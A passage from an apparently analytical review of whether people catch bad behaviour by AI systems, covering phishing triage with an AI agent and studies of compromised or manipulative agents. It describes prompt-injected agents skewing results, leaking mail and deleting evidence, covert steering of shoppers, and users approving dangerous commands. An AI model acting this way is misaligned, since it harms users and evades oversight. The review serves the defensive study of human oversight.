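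An employee who reports a harmless email may have trouble finding it again. Outlook, like the bank's system, moves a reported email out of the inbox, typically to the Deleted Items folder, and does not move it back after a "clean" verdict. One administrator complained in *Feedback to users who report phishing*, a thread on Microsoft's forum, that the notification gives only the subject line and that Outlook's search leaves out deleted items by default. The employee therefore has to know which folder to check.

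The wait for a verdict may matter more than the search. Microsoft says its triage agent usually reaches a verdict within 15 minutes. Customers who sent suspicious emails to Microsoft for human review often used to wait several hours, according to *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (JeffreyPinkston, 2025). If the email is a client's order or a request with a deadline, the sender waits too.

### The search for similar cases

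A confirmed report is valuable mainly because it helps staff find the other copies of the same attack. At the university, this takes specialists. Two lecturers in one department received recognisably the same scam within minutes of each other, but the sender's address, the subject and the wording all differed. To find a feature the copies share, the mail administrators need the hidden routing data in the original email, which is lost when a user forwards it in the usual way. The help desk then has to ask the reporter to send the email again in another format, and some reporters never answer.

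Mistakes at this stage affect people who reported nothing. If the administrators block a feature that a fake Dropbox notice shares with real ones, everyone stops receiving real Dropbox notices. Blocked emails can be released, but the team that removes emails from inboxes can't recover them afterwards, so a manager has to approve each deletion. This caution takes time, and the attack continues in the meantime. One administrator said that dozens more people could lose their accounts in the 10 to 15 minutes it took to respond to a phishing email sent from a hijacked university account.

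Even a careful block may fail. In one case, a user wrote back that emails from a blocked address were still arriving. The help desk noticed that this report differed from the others and escalated it. The administrators then found that the attacker had put the address in a part of the email their rule didn't check. If someone had closed that report in bulk, the block would have stayed broken.

### Microsoft's trial of an AI triage agent

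The best measurements of the review step come from an experiment by Microsoft, which sells the tool being tested. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes how 167 professional security analysts from outside the company each judged whether 25 emails were malicious. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which experts judged to be malicious.

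Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- **Control (52 analysts):** They saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware (56 analysts):** They saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, along with its verdict and reasons for every email.
- **Blind (59 analysts):** They saw the same order as the aware group, but nobody told them that an agent had produced it.

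The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see how people would respond to them. Each planted error reversed the agent's verdict on an email and attached a plausible explanation taken from a similar email. Each analyst got 25 emails, five malicious and 20 harmless. The agent appeared to have wrongly cleared one of the malicious emails and wrongly flagged one of the harmless ones.

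Analysts in the control group caught 79% of the malicious emails on average (a recall of 0.79), but only 42% of the emails they called malicious really were (a precision of 0.42). The scoring may have encouraged false alarms, since it gave four points for a correct answer on a malicious email and one for a correct answer on a harmless one. Precision would be lower in practice, because 20% of the test emails were malicious, compared with 12% of the original sample. At 12%, the same error rates would give a precision of roughly a quarter.

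#### Where the headline figure comes from

Bono calculates that the agent would help analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The calculation uses the aware group's results on the flagged emails, although that group judged all 25. It assumes that the agent makes no errors and that, as in the actual product, nobody reviews the emails it clears. Analysts would then see only the 12% of emails that are malicious, and Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this shorter queue.

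The advantage falls to 5.0 times if the agent has 80% precision and recall, close to what Microsoft measures internally on larger samples. It falls further, to 3.1 times, if 20% of reports are also malicious.

Bono's other headline result, a 77% improvement in accuracy, also assumes an error-free agent. Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. An error-free agent sends the analysts no harmless emails, so their precision must be perfect. If the agent has 80% precision and recall, the improvement is 48%. The improvement comes entirely from precision, since recall was 0.70 with the agent and 0.79 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

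In Microsoft's announcement, JeffreyPinkston reports the result as "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", omitting "per minute". The omission matters because even with an error-free agent, analysts would find at most 17% more of the malicious emails in the same queue.

#### What happened when the agent was wrong

When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. Bono had told the aware group that about one in twenty of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts would be wrong, but the warning was evidently not enough. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the comparison rests on about a hundred judgements, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

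Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. The agent had actually classified these emails correctly, so some were probably easy to recognise. The emails it gets wrong in practice are likely to be harder for people too. If so, unaided analysts would miss more than 17% of them.

When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, the aware group agreed with it 54% of the time. The control group, without prompting, called the same kind of email malicious 48% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Both groups were wrong about half the time, so human review did little to correct this kind of error.

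Bono concludes that people should not spend time on emails the agent has cleared, because they tend to agree with it. Skipping those emails would raise their miss rate from 46% to 100%. Whether the time saved justifies this depends on how long the reviews take. The published table gives about 2 "seconds" per email, which isn't long enough to open the folder of screenshots and files that came with each one. The times make sense as minutes, in which case the "full corpus" column gives the time for all 25 emails, about 57 minutes for the control group and 50 for the aware group.

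Read this way, an aware analyst spent about 37 minutes on the 20 cleared emails, which included one malicious email, and had a 54% chance of catching it. That works out to a little over an hour for each extra case found, whereas unaided analysts working through the whole queue needed about 14 minutes for each case they found. An hour may be too long to spend on an ordinary phishing email that other people have probably reported too, but it would be little time to spend on catching a hijacked agent with access to the payroll.

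### A thousand reports a week

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 reports a week and 120 of them (12%) concern a real attack. The table compares checking every report by hand with letting an agent close the ones it judges harmless. Suppose also that unaided analysts recognise 79% of the real cases, as in Microsoft's trial, and that the agent has 80% precision and recall. The agent would then pass on 120 reports, 96 of them real, and analysts would confirm 88% of the real ones.

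| | 5 minutes per report | 30 minutes per report |
|---|---|---|
| **Every report checked by hand** | | |
| Hours per week | 83 | 500 |
| Time per real case received (120) | 42 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| Time per real case recognised (95) | 53 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| **Agent closes reports it judges harmless** | | |
| Hours per week | 10 | 60 |
| Time per real case recognised (84) | 7 minutes | 43 minutes |

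Checking reports by hand would take two people working 40-hour weeks if each report took 5 minutes, and more than twelve if each took 30 minutes. A large company could easily afford two people but would probably not pay for more than twelve. The dispute over review times therefore matters more to the decision than the exact share of harmless reports. At the trial's average of about 2.3 minutes per email, the total would fall to 38 hours, but those analysts had all the evidence prepared for them and did not have to write replies or search for other copies.

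The agent saves between 73 and 440 hours a week but misses about 11 more real attacks. It would also prevent many false alarms. If unaided analysts erred as often as they did in the trial, they would declare over 300 harmless emails malicious each week, compared with about 13 for analysts who saw only what the agent had flagged. Each of those errors could lead someone to block a genuine sender or delete genuine email.

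None of these figures includes the reporters' own time. If 880 people each lose three minutes (an invented figure) getting a harmless email back, that adds 44 hours a week, over half the time the security team spends at 5 minutes per report. No manager attributes this lost time to reporting, because each person loses so little.

Reports about AI agents could take much more time to check per real case. In the example from the first section, where an attacker had compromised ten out of 100,000 sessions, users sent five real reports and about 500 false ones. Checking them all at 5 minutes each would take 42 hours, or about 8 hours per compromised session found. At 30 minutes each, it would take over 250 hours, or about 50 hours per compromised session found. The longer time seems more realistic for agents, since a reviewer may have to retrace what the agent read and did.

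### The extra cost of simulations

Simulated attacks also produce reports that somebody has to check. The first time the university sent out fake phishing emails, calls from staff and students overwhelmed the help desk. In a real attack, the mail administrators would have stopped the reports by blocking the emails, but they could not block a test meant to reach people. The security team suspended the simulations.

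*To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources* (Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem at a European company with more than 30,000 employees. The company had abandoned an earlier simulation during testing because reports and queries overwhelmed its service desk. About 500 users had produced roughly 500 mistaken reports a month, and staff had to process each by hand. A manager expected at least 10,000 a month once the simulation covered 22,500 people. At 5 minutes each, those would take over 800 hours a month, or about five full-time staff.

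Staff at other organisations may not report at this rate. At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, about 21,000 employees sent some 1,200 reports a month, including reports of simulations. That is one for every 17 employees, whereas the European company's test users were sending about one each.

When the company tried again, choosing a supplier took 14 months. Brunken and colleagues estimate that staff spent nearly 1,800 hours, worth about €54,000, before the company launched the simulation, and they call this estimate conservative. It excludes the price of the product and the cost of running it, but includes time spent on a training package bought from the same supplier. Automatic sorting of reported emails was one of the company's main requirements, but none of the suppliers it considered met all of them.

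An organisation that stages faults in its AI agents to measure how often users report them should expect similar costs. It can avoid some of these costs by labelling each staged fault in its own records, so that software can recognise the resulting reports, thank the senders and close the reports without an analyst. The university's email system could not do this.

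## Whether users notice that an agent has been compromised

Li and colleagues tested whether 303 people recruited online would notice staged attacks on AI agents. How much participants could notice depended partly on the visible signs each attack left.

### What a compromise leaves to see

The trace an attack leaves determines what a user has to do to find it.

| Trace | Example | What would expose it |
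|---|---|---|
| Visible damage | A file agent deletes a folder | The loss itself |
| Odd content in the answer | A letter in English contains a German word | Reading the answer closely |
| A plausible but skewed result | A hiring agent ranks a weak candidate first | Redoing part of the task |
| An action the answer never mentions | A mail agent sends out private data | Searching the agent's logs |

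Users can notice visible damage without watching for it, but only after the harm is done, and a user who finds a folder missing may blame a bug or their own instructions. If the agent's actions are hidden, even redoing the task may reveal nothing. Hidden actions are common in security tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of successful injections that left no sign in the agent's final answer.

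### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with a working email program, CVs, a code library and other realistic files. Over half of their participants used language models every day, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each participant did three of nine tasks with an agent's help in a session of about 40 minutes. The platform compromised the agent in all three tasks. In trial runs the attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time, so almost every participant encountered three successful attacks.

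In all nine tasks, the user could have missed the damage. Six ended in a plausible but skewed result. The agents favoured a job candidate with inflated qualifications, gave a patient an alarming depression score that the questionnaire didn't support, misjudged a programmer's code, recommended a malicious software package, backed up an answer with invented citations, and overstated one taxi firm's price by $10 to favour another. Two other agents left odd details in their output. One used the German spelling "Universität" in an English cover letter, and the other carried a mention of heart surgery over from a medical appointment into a flight booking. In the ninth task, the mail agent described earlier deleted the evidence of its leak.

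Participants also received a warning, as a single notice at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced suspicious output. The researchers later asked whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's work. The share who had noticed something was 8.6% with the single notice, 20.0% with the constant reminder, and 25.0% with the interrupting alert.

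Far fewer could explain what was wrong. With the one-time notice, 2.7% correctly described the attack, compared with 17.2% with the alert. Before the experiment, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they did no better than less confident participants, noticing 8.0% of attacks compared with 8.9%.

Li and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it appears from their counts to be a share of attacks. They report that 85 people (28%) noticed at least one attack, which is twice the overall rate of 14.1% across the three groups. Both figures can be right only if the 14.1% is a share of attacks, because each person had three chances to notice one.

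### Absorbed in the task

Li and colleagues blame users' failure to notice a compromised agent on what they call task-focused tunnelling, in which people put their attention into finishing the job and have none left for the agent's behaviour. One participant who noticed no risk alerts explained, "I was more focused on solving problems". Only 24% of the people who received the one-time notice registered it. Other participants checked the first few items an agent produced, found them correct and trusted the rest.

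The effect of the interrupting alert supports this account more for some tasks than for others. The rate of noticing rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for the invented citations, both of which a user could check quickly. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for the taxi prices and from 9.3% to 15% for the mail agent, where participants who stopped to look would still have had to find out the real fare or search for a message that the agent had deleted. Each alert figure comes from about 20 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the pattern makes sense, because a warning can restore someone's attention without giving them a way to check the answer.

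Li and colleagues also argue that people know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. Participants rated the medical attack as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But in the sample questionnaire that Li and colleagues published, this rating comes just after the manipulation is revealed. If the medical questionnaire used the same order, the rating doesn't show that participants recognised the risk while they worked.

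People who said they had little trust in the agent during a task noticed more attacks than the rest (23% against 7%). But they reported their trust afterwards, so noticing something odd may have lowered it.

The study also doesn't show that expertise is a handicap, a claim Li and colleagues call the "Expert's Paradox". In the group with the one-time notice, technical professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks (about 14 of 207) and other participants noticed 9.6% (about 33 of 342), a gap that chance could easily produce. The safer conclusion is that technical experts did no better than other participants, even on the two programming tasks.

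### How far to trust the HAT-Lab figures

People would probably report a problem less often than the 8.6% suggests. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. They also asked everyone a direct question, whereas employees normally move on to the next task without being asked. The questionnaire for one task also explained what the attacker had done, so participants may have been expecting a trick when they answered questions about later tasks.

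Attacks may also have been harder to notice than they would be at work, because participants had never used these agents before and were handling invented patients and other people's mail. Someone who takes the same taxi every week, for example, would be more likely to notice a wrong fare.

The study has no false-alarm rate because it had no group with uncompromised agents. Some participants may have been reacting to an ordinary language model mistake, or may have decided that something must have been odd because they were asked about it. In the group with the one-time notice, people flagged about 47 attacks but correctly described only about 15. They also flagged the mail agent, which had hidden the traces of what it did, slightly more often than the cover letter with a German word in it. The difference is only one or two people, but if participants were mainly reacting to visible traces,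 they should have flagged the cover letter far more often.

Inconsistent group sizes are a separate problem for the comparison between warnings. Li and colleagues describe randomly assigning participants to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of 14.1% fits the unequal groups, while the balanced ones would give about 18%. If the table is right, the assignment did not go as described, and people in the smaller groups may have differed in ways other than the warning they saw. The rise from 8.6% to 25.0% is too large to dismiss for that reason, but somebody should repeat the experiment.

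An organisation would also struggle to reproduce the interrupting alert, which appeared only when the output was suspicious, because it would need software that can recognise such output. Accurate software could report the attack without waiting for the user, while frequent false alarms would teach people to dismiss the alerts. The constant reminder needs no detector, so its 20.0% figure is a better guide to what a warning could achieve in practice.

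Participants who missed the attack despite seeing the reminder or the alert often trusted AI more afterwards. Some explained that the warnings made them feel the system was protecting them.

Even if few users notice an attack, one that reaches many people could still be reported. In the taxi task, the attacker had tampered with a tool, and a real tool might serve a whole company. Among participants shown the one-time notice, 7.9% sensed something wrong with the taxi prices. If a third of them had reported it (an assumed figure), the chance of at least one report would be under 3% with one user and about 74% with 50.

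### When checking is part of the job

People do better when they have a reason to check, though not as well as they think. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic tests fail in two, and had a silent fault that the tests didn't catch in the other two. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. None of the faults was an attack, but a silent fault, like a skewed result, leaves work that looks finished and sound.

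Participants readily spotted the faults that made tests fail, but they fixed the silent faults in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent fault remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so they had little reason to report a problem.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, these people did more than run the required tests, but in 23 the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the fault immediately, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not have. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of those they didn't recognize what it meant.

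Generic checks would be even weaker against an attacker. A user who asks a hijacked agent to review its own work is relying on a system that the attacker may control. The success rate also varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing one, so the average of 39% is a poor guide to how often people would find any other fault. An attacker who knew this would choose a fault that people rarely find.

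Developers may check less carefully in their ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers have difficulty reviewing an agent's code and cope by treating passed tests as a guarantee that it is correct. An attacker only has to get past the tests to fool these developers.

Skill helped in this experiment, unlike in HAT-Lab. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But participants could read and run the faulty code, so skilled programmers could apply their skill to it.

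Feedback may help too. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent faults before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to make an extra check in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement may come from practice.

A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, users of an agent that usually works well will become less alert again very soon after a failure.

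### Approving actions without reading them

For attacks that work behind the scenes, a permission prompt may be the only trace the user ever sees.

Many people don't read these prompts. In a screening survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is tiny, but a much larger test had a similar result.

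Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who supervised the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Developers whose own work is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic was also using the results to promote an automatic check that replaces most prompts and that blocked 89% of the same commands.

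In the experiment, testers refused six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through. Commands that fool the software may be hard for anyone to recognise, but a user acting as a second line of defence would have to catch them.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even a user who read every one would approve nearly all of them, which makes this figure weak evidence of carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. They may read plans more closely, or have more opinions about how to do a job than about individual commands.

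*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, it might show a routine-looking command to run a script but not what the script would do.

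Clearer prompts may therefore help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions. Each prompt described the action in plain words. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

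The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those that went too far and stopped about 60%, far more than the 13.6% stopped in Anthropic's experiment. Plain wording may explain part of the difference, and so may how often bad actions appeared. More than a third of the assistant's actions went too far, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and real attacks would be even rarer.

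Yan's participants also judged some overreaching actions to be harmless. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport unasked to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call, the approval rate falls to 32%. A hijacked agent could exploit this tolerance by choosing actions that look helpful.

Showing people fewer prompts did not make them stricter. Another group in Yan's study set general rules in advance, such as rules about spending money or deleting files, and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw, but it does not support the idea that people will read prompts properly once there are fewer of them.

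The same study provides the closest figure to a false-alarm rate. Participants who decided on every action refused about 6% of the necessary ones, though some may have done so because they preferred to do those things themselves. Even so, a company should be wary of treating each refusal as a report. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, ten of them compromised, assume one decision per session. Users who refused 60% of the bad actions and 6% of the good ones would flag six compromised sessions and about 6,000 harmless ones.

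### Learning an agent's habits

People can sometimes supervise agents fairly well. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents that operate web pages on a user's behalf, and pages designed to trick visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trick when they supervised an agent. But they also focused on the path the agent was taking and lost sight of the rest of the page, so they could have missed an attack elsewhere on the screen.

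Long-term users know how their agent normally behaves, which none of these participants did. Someone who has watched the same agent book travel for six months knows which firms it usually picks and what it usually asks. They might notice a sudden change even if the result looked plausible to a stranger.

Anthropic's usage study fits this idea. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it at 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. They also approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users may have learned when to step in. But users who no longer see prompts have to interrupt to stop an action, so the higher rate may partly reflect interruptions that replace refusals at a prompt.

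The experiments offer little evidence that general experience with AI helps. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between how much people had used agents and how many silent faults they fixed. In HAT-Lab, frequent users of AI noticed 8.0% of attacks and less frequent users 10.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both results concern experience with AI tools in general, so knowing one particular agent well may still help.

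Having seen or heard of AI failing may help users notice attacks more than hours of use do. HAT-Lab participants who had experienced or heard of problems with AI, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for those who hadn't. Months of trouble-free work could make users less likely to notice attacks. One participant, a teacher, used to believe that AI needed double or triple checking "but this was just fine", although the agent had been compromised in every task the teacher did.

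## Whether users notice that an agent is manipulating them

Users may eventually discover the bad result of an agent's mistake, but successful manipulation leaves them pleased with the result and with no reason to report anything. For example, a traveller whose agent has talked them into an overpriced hotel believes that they chose a good one.

### Shoppers who were content with the result

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so these were no better on average than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others chatted with an agent running on one of five leading language models. Depending on the group, the agent only listed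 sponsored books first, promoted them, promoted them with a "Sponsored" label, or promoted them while hiding its intent.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had sensed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. The table leaves out the labelled version. The two approximate figures are calculated from other published figures.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Sensed bias | Share of the products they named that were sponsored |
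|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | about 12% | 24.4% |
| Agent, sponsored books first | 26.8% | about 10% | 37.6% |
| Agent told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Agent told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Those who used the persuading agent picked one about 60% of the time, and more than three-quarters of them did not notice the manipulation.

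They also seemed satisfied. People who used any version of the agent rated the experience more highly than people who used the search page. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Participants could decide again after learning which books were sponsored, and the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuading agent. Roughly six in seven of those who had kept a book still wanted it.

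The agent may still have harmed them, since the alternative was a dollar and they might have preferred a different book to both. But a person who would keep the book even after hearing about the trick is unlikely to have complained before they knew.

### Few notice, but they are often right

People who sensed bias from the persuading agent were usually right about what it was promoting. The agent's descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than its descriptions of other books, and almost always contained superlatives or emotional language. Anyone who became suspicious could look back at the descriptions on the screen and find the favoured title, which would also give an investigator something specific to check.

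However, the 80.1% isn't the precision a reporting system would achieve, because everyone in that group was dealing with an agent that was persuading them. The closest available figure for how often people suspect an innocent agent is the 10% who sensed bias when the agent only listed sponsored books first, though that agent wasn't entirely innocent. Suppose one conversation in 100 involves a persuading agent and everyone who senses bias reports it. Then 10,000 conversations would produce about 22 reports of persuading agents and about 950 reports of other agents, a precision of about 2%.

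Telling the agent to hide its intent made it harder to notice, but also less effective. Compared with the agent that only listed sponsored books first, the openly persuasive agent led to about 34 more sponsored choices per 100 people, and about 13 more people sensed bias. The covert agent led to about 14 more sponsored choices, and about 5 more people sensed bias. Both therefore gained between two and three extra choices for each extra person who sensed bias. On this rough calculation, the covert agent was noticed less mainly because it persuaded less.

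An agent can also steer people through what it leaves out. Salvi and colleagues found that the tactics most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. The association may not be causal, since the agents chose their own tactics in response to each conversation. But it suggests why manipulation is hard to notice, because a reader who sees a dull description can't tell whether the book is dull or the agent made it sound that way.

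### A flag beside every message

All of these participants answered a direct question about bias. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested something closer to real reporting. They gave 150 people a chatbot with a small flag icon that they could click on any message they thought was manipulative. Participants planned a trip to Paris and then researched a work presentation. Of the chatbot's 28 messages, the researchers scripted ten to contain manipulation, two for each of five tactics:

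- **Flattery:** The chatbot complimented the user's judgement and then made a suggestion.
- **Brand bias:** It described one option warmly and the alternative in a single plain sentence.
- **False humanity:** It claimed a memory or a physical sensation, such as remembering the smell of bread.
- **Sneaking:** It introduced a topic the user hadn't asked about as though it followed naturally.
- **Harmful advice:** It encouraged the user to ignore a risk, for instance by sharing client names in the presentation.

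One group got no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. For the last two groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when separate software detected manipulation, and a prompt named the suspected tactic. One of these groups could dismiss the prompt, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

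| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative messages flagged, on average | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The median flagging rate was 0% in every group, and 120 of the 150 participants (80%) flagged none of the ten manipulative messages. Flagging rates did not differ significantly between groups, but the dismissible warning was the only form of help that significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steering.

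People in the last two groups may have seen no need to flag a message that software had already pointed out, especially if they had just written a reply about it. This could explain their low flagging rates. But participants also rated how present manipulation had been in the conversation overall. The average was 3.12 out of 7 for people who saw the dismissible warning and 3.51 for people who had no help, and this difference was again not significant. If the warned group had noticed much more manipulation but not flagged it, their average rating should have been higher.

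People who were looking for the manipulation could recognise it. The two lead researchers, working separately with written definitions and without seeing the script, each found manipulation in 45 of 51 scripted messages and in only 2 of 99 harmless ones. They had designed the study, so their accuracy is a high standard for judging the participants. The participants were trying to plan a trip, and only the briefed groups had received definitions in advance.

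#### Flattery and the choice of hotel

Participants flagged 14.0% of the false claims to human experience, 4.0% of the flattery, 2.0% of the sneaking, and 2.0% of the harmful advice. They evidently notice an implausible claim, such as a chatbot remembering a bakery, more readily than a compliment. Participants followed the suggestions that came with flattery 77.0% of the time, the highest rate for any tactic.

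Every participant saw the flattering version, so the study can't show whether flattery caused them to follow the suggestion, or how many would have accepted it without a compliment. Some of the suggestions may have been good.

The choice of hotel is better evidence of harm. The chatbot praised a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose it (about 15 people), compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissible warning (about 4). With so few people, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Nobody had to pay for the hotel, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money.

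#### What is missing about harmless messages

Participants could also flag the 18 harmless messages, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report flags only on the manipulative ones. The experiment therefore measures recall but not precision. Someone who flagged messages at random would have raised the flagging rate as much as someone who understood what the chatbot was doing.

Measured against the script, the warning software gave each person who saw its warnings about nine correct ones and four false alarms on messages meant to be harmless. That many false alarms may have led some participants to reject the chatbot's good suggestions as well as the bad ones. Participants also made choices after harmless messages, which could show whether this happened, but the published results don't cover those choices.

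As with phishing, low reporting rates matter less when many people encounter the same problem. One participant in five flagged at least one of the ten manipulative messages. If users flagged at that rate and acted independently, a group of ten would produce at least one correct flag 89% of the time. A company's ability to pick out that flag would depend on how many flags users put on harmless messages, which is unknown.

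### Recognising influence without objecting to it

A user may notice that an agent is trying to persuade them without thinking it is doing anything wrong. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing that persuasion was its goal.

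People who received no disclosure scored about 4.6 out of 7 on questions about whether they had recognised the attempt to persuade them, but only about 2.6 on whether the chatbot had tried to manipulate them. The low manipulation score may be reasonable, since the chatbot relied on facts and arguments, although it also concealed its purpose. Participants knew they were hearing from a campaign, which would have made that purpose fairly easy to guess.

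Another group read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its goal, before the conversation. Their average score for manipulation was still only about 3.2, below the midpoint of the scale, and their average anger was close to the bottom of its scale. People who don't feel aggrieved are probably less likely to complain, even if they know what the chatbot is doing.

In the experiment described in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an agent advised 488 people on everyday topics while secretly steering them towards a belief that would hurt them, such as that risky investments are generally a good idea. About half of the participants used DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative replies, highlights the relevant words and explains what the agent may be trying to achieve.

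Those without it moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief. They rated their trust in the agent's good intentions at 5.02 out of 7 and its advice as slightly biased, at 4.30, so some of them probably noticed a slant without suspecting a motive. Users like these may not report the agent, because they can easily attribute the slant to its limited knowledge.

People who used DISARM trusted the agent's intentions less, at 3.51, but challenged its motives in only 4.6% of their 1,927 messages. They didn't push back at all in 40.5%, disputed what the agent had said in 28.4%, and tried to redirect it in 24.0%, for example by asking for other options. Perhaps a third of the 1,927 messages came before the first warning, which appeared after the agent's third reply. Even if every challenge came after that warning, challenges would make up only about 7% of the later messages.

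Users who complain about manipulation may describe it as something else. One participant asked the agent to "stop pushing the paid apps". A security team that searched its reports for the word "manipulation" would miss this complaint, and a form that offered only "manipulative" and "not manipulative" might discourage the user from sending it.

### A judgement that trained readers find difficult

Outside observers also find it hard to judge whether a conversation is manipulative. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations between 1,035 people and agents that were either neutral or had a hidden aim. Some hidden aims were harmful, and others were meant to benefit the user. People whose agent had a harmful aim had twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

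Two trained annotators rated a sample of 17 conversations to check that the agents had behaved as instructed. They gave the same manipulation score, on a five-point scale, in only six. Most of their disagreements must have been small, since their overall agreement was moderate. However, they could study the complete conversation, while a user has to judge the agent while also trying to solve a problem.

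The annotators agreed much more often on how far the agent had pursued its hidden aim, giving the same score in 13 of the 17 conversations. They presumably knew what the aim was, which would have helped them agree. Still, users filling in a reporting form might answer "Was the agent pushing you towards something?" more consistently than "Was the agent manipulative?"

Shen and colleagues also tested whether earlier methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion in text could identify the conversations that changed people's minds most. Of nine automatic scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to the size of the change, and the relationship was weak. A subtle suggestion may persuade people where obviously manipulative language fails. Training people to look for suspicious language could therefore lead them to report more failed manipulation without catching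 much of the manipulation that works.

Shen and colleagues asked participants how manipulative the agent had seemed but didn't report the answers in their paper, so the study doesn't establish how often users notice manipulation.

### When users reward the behaviour

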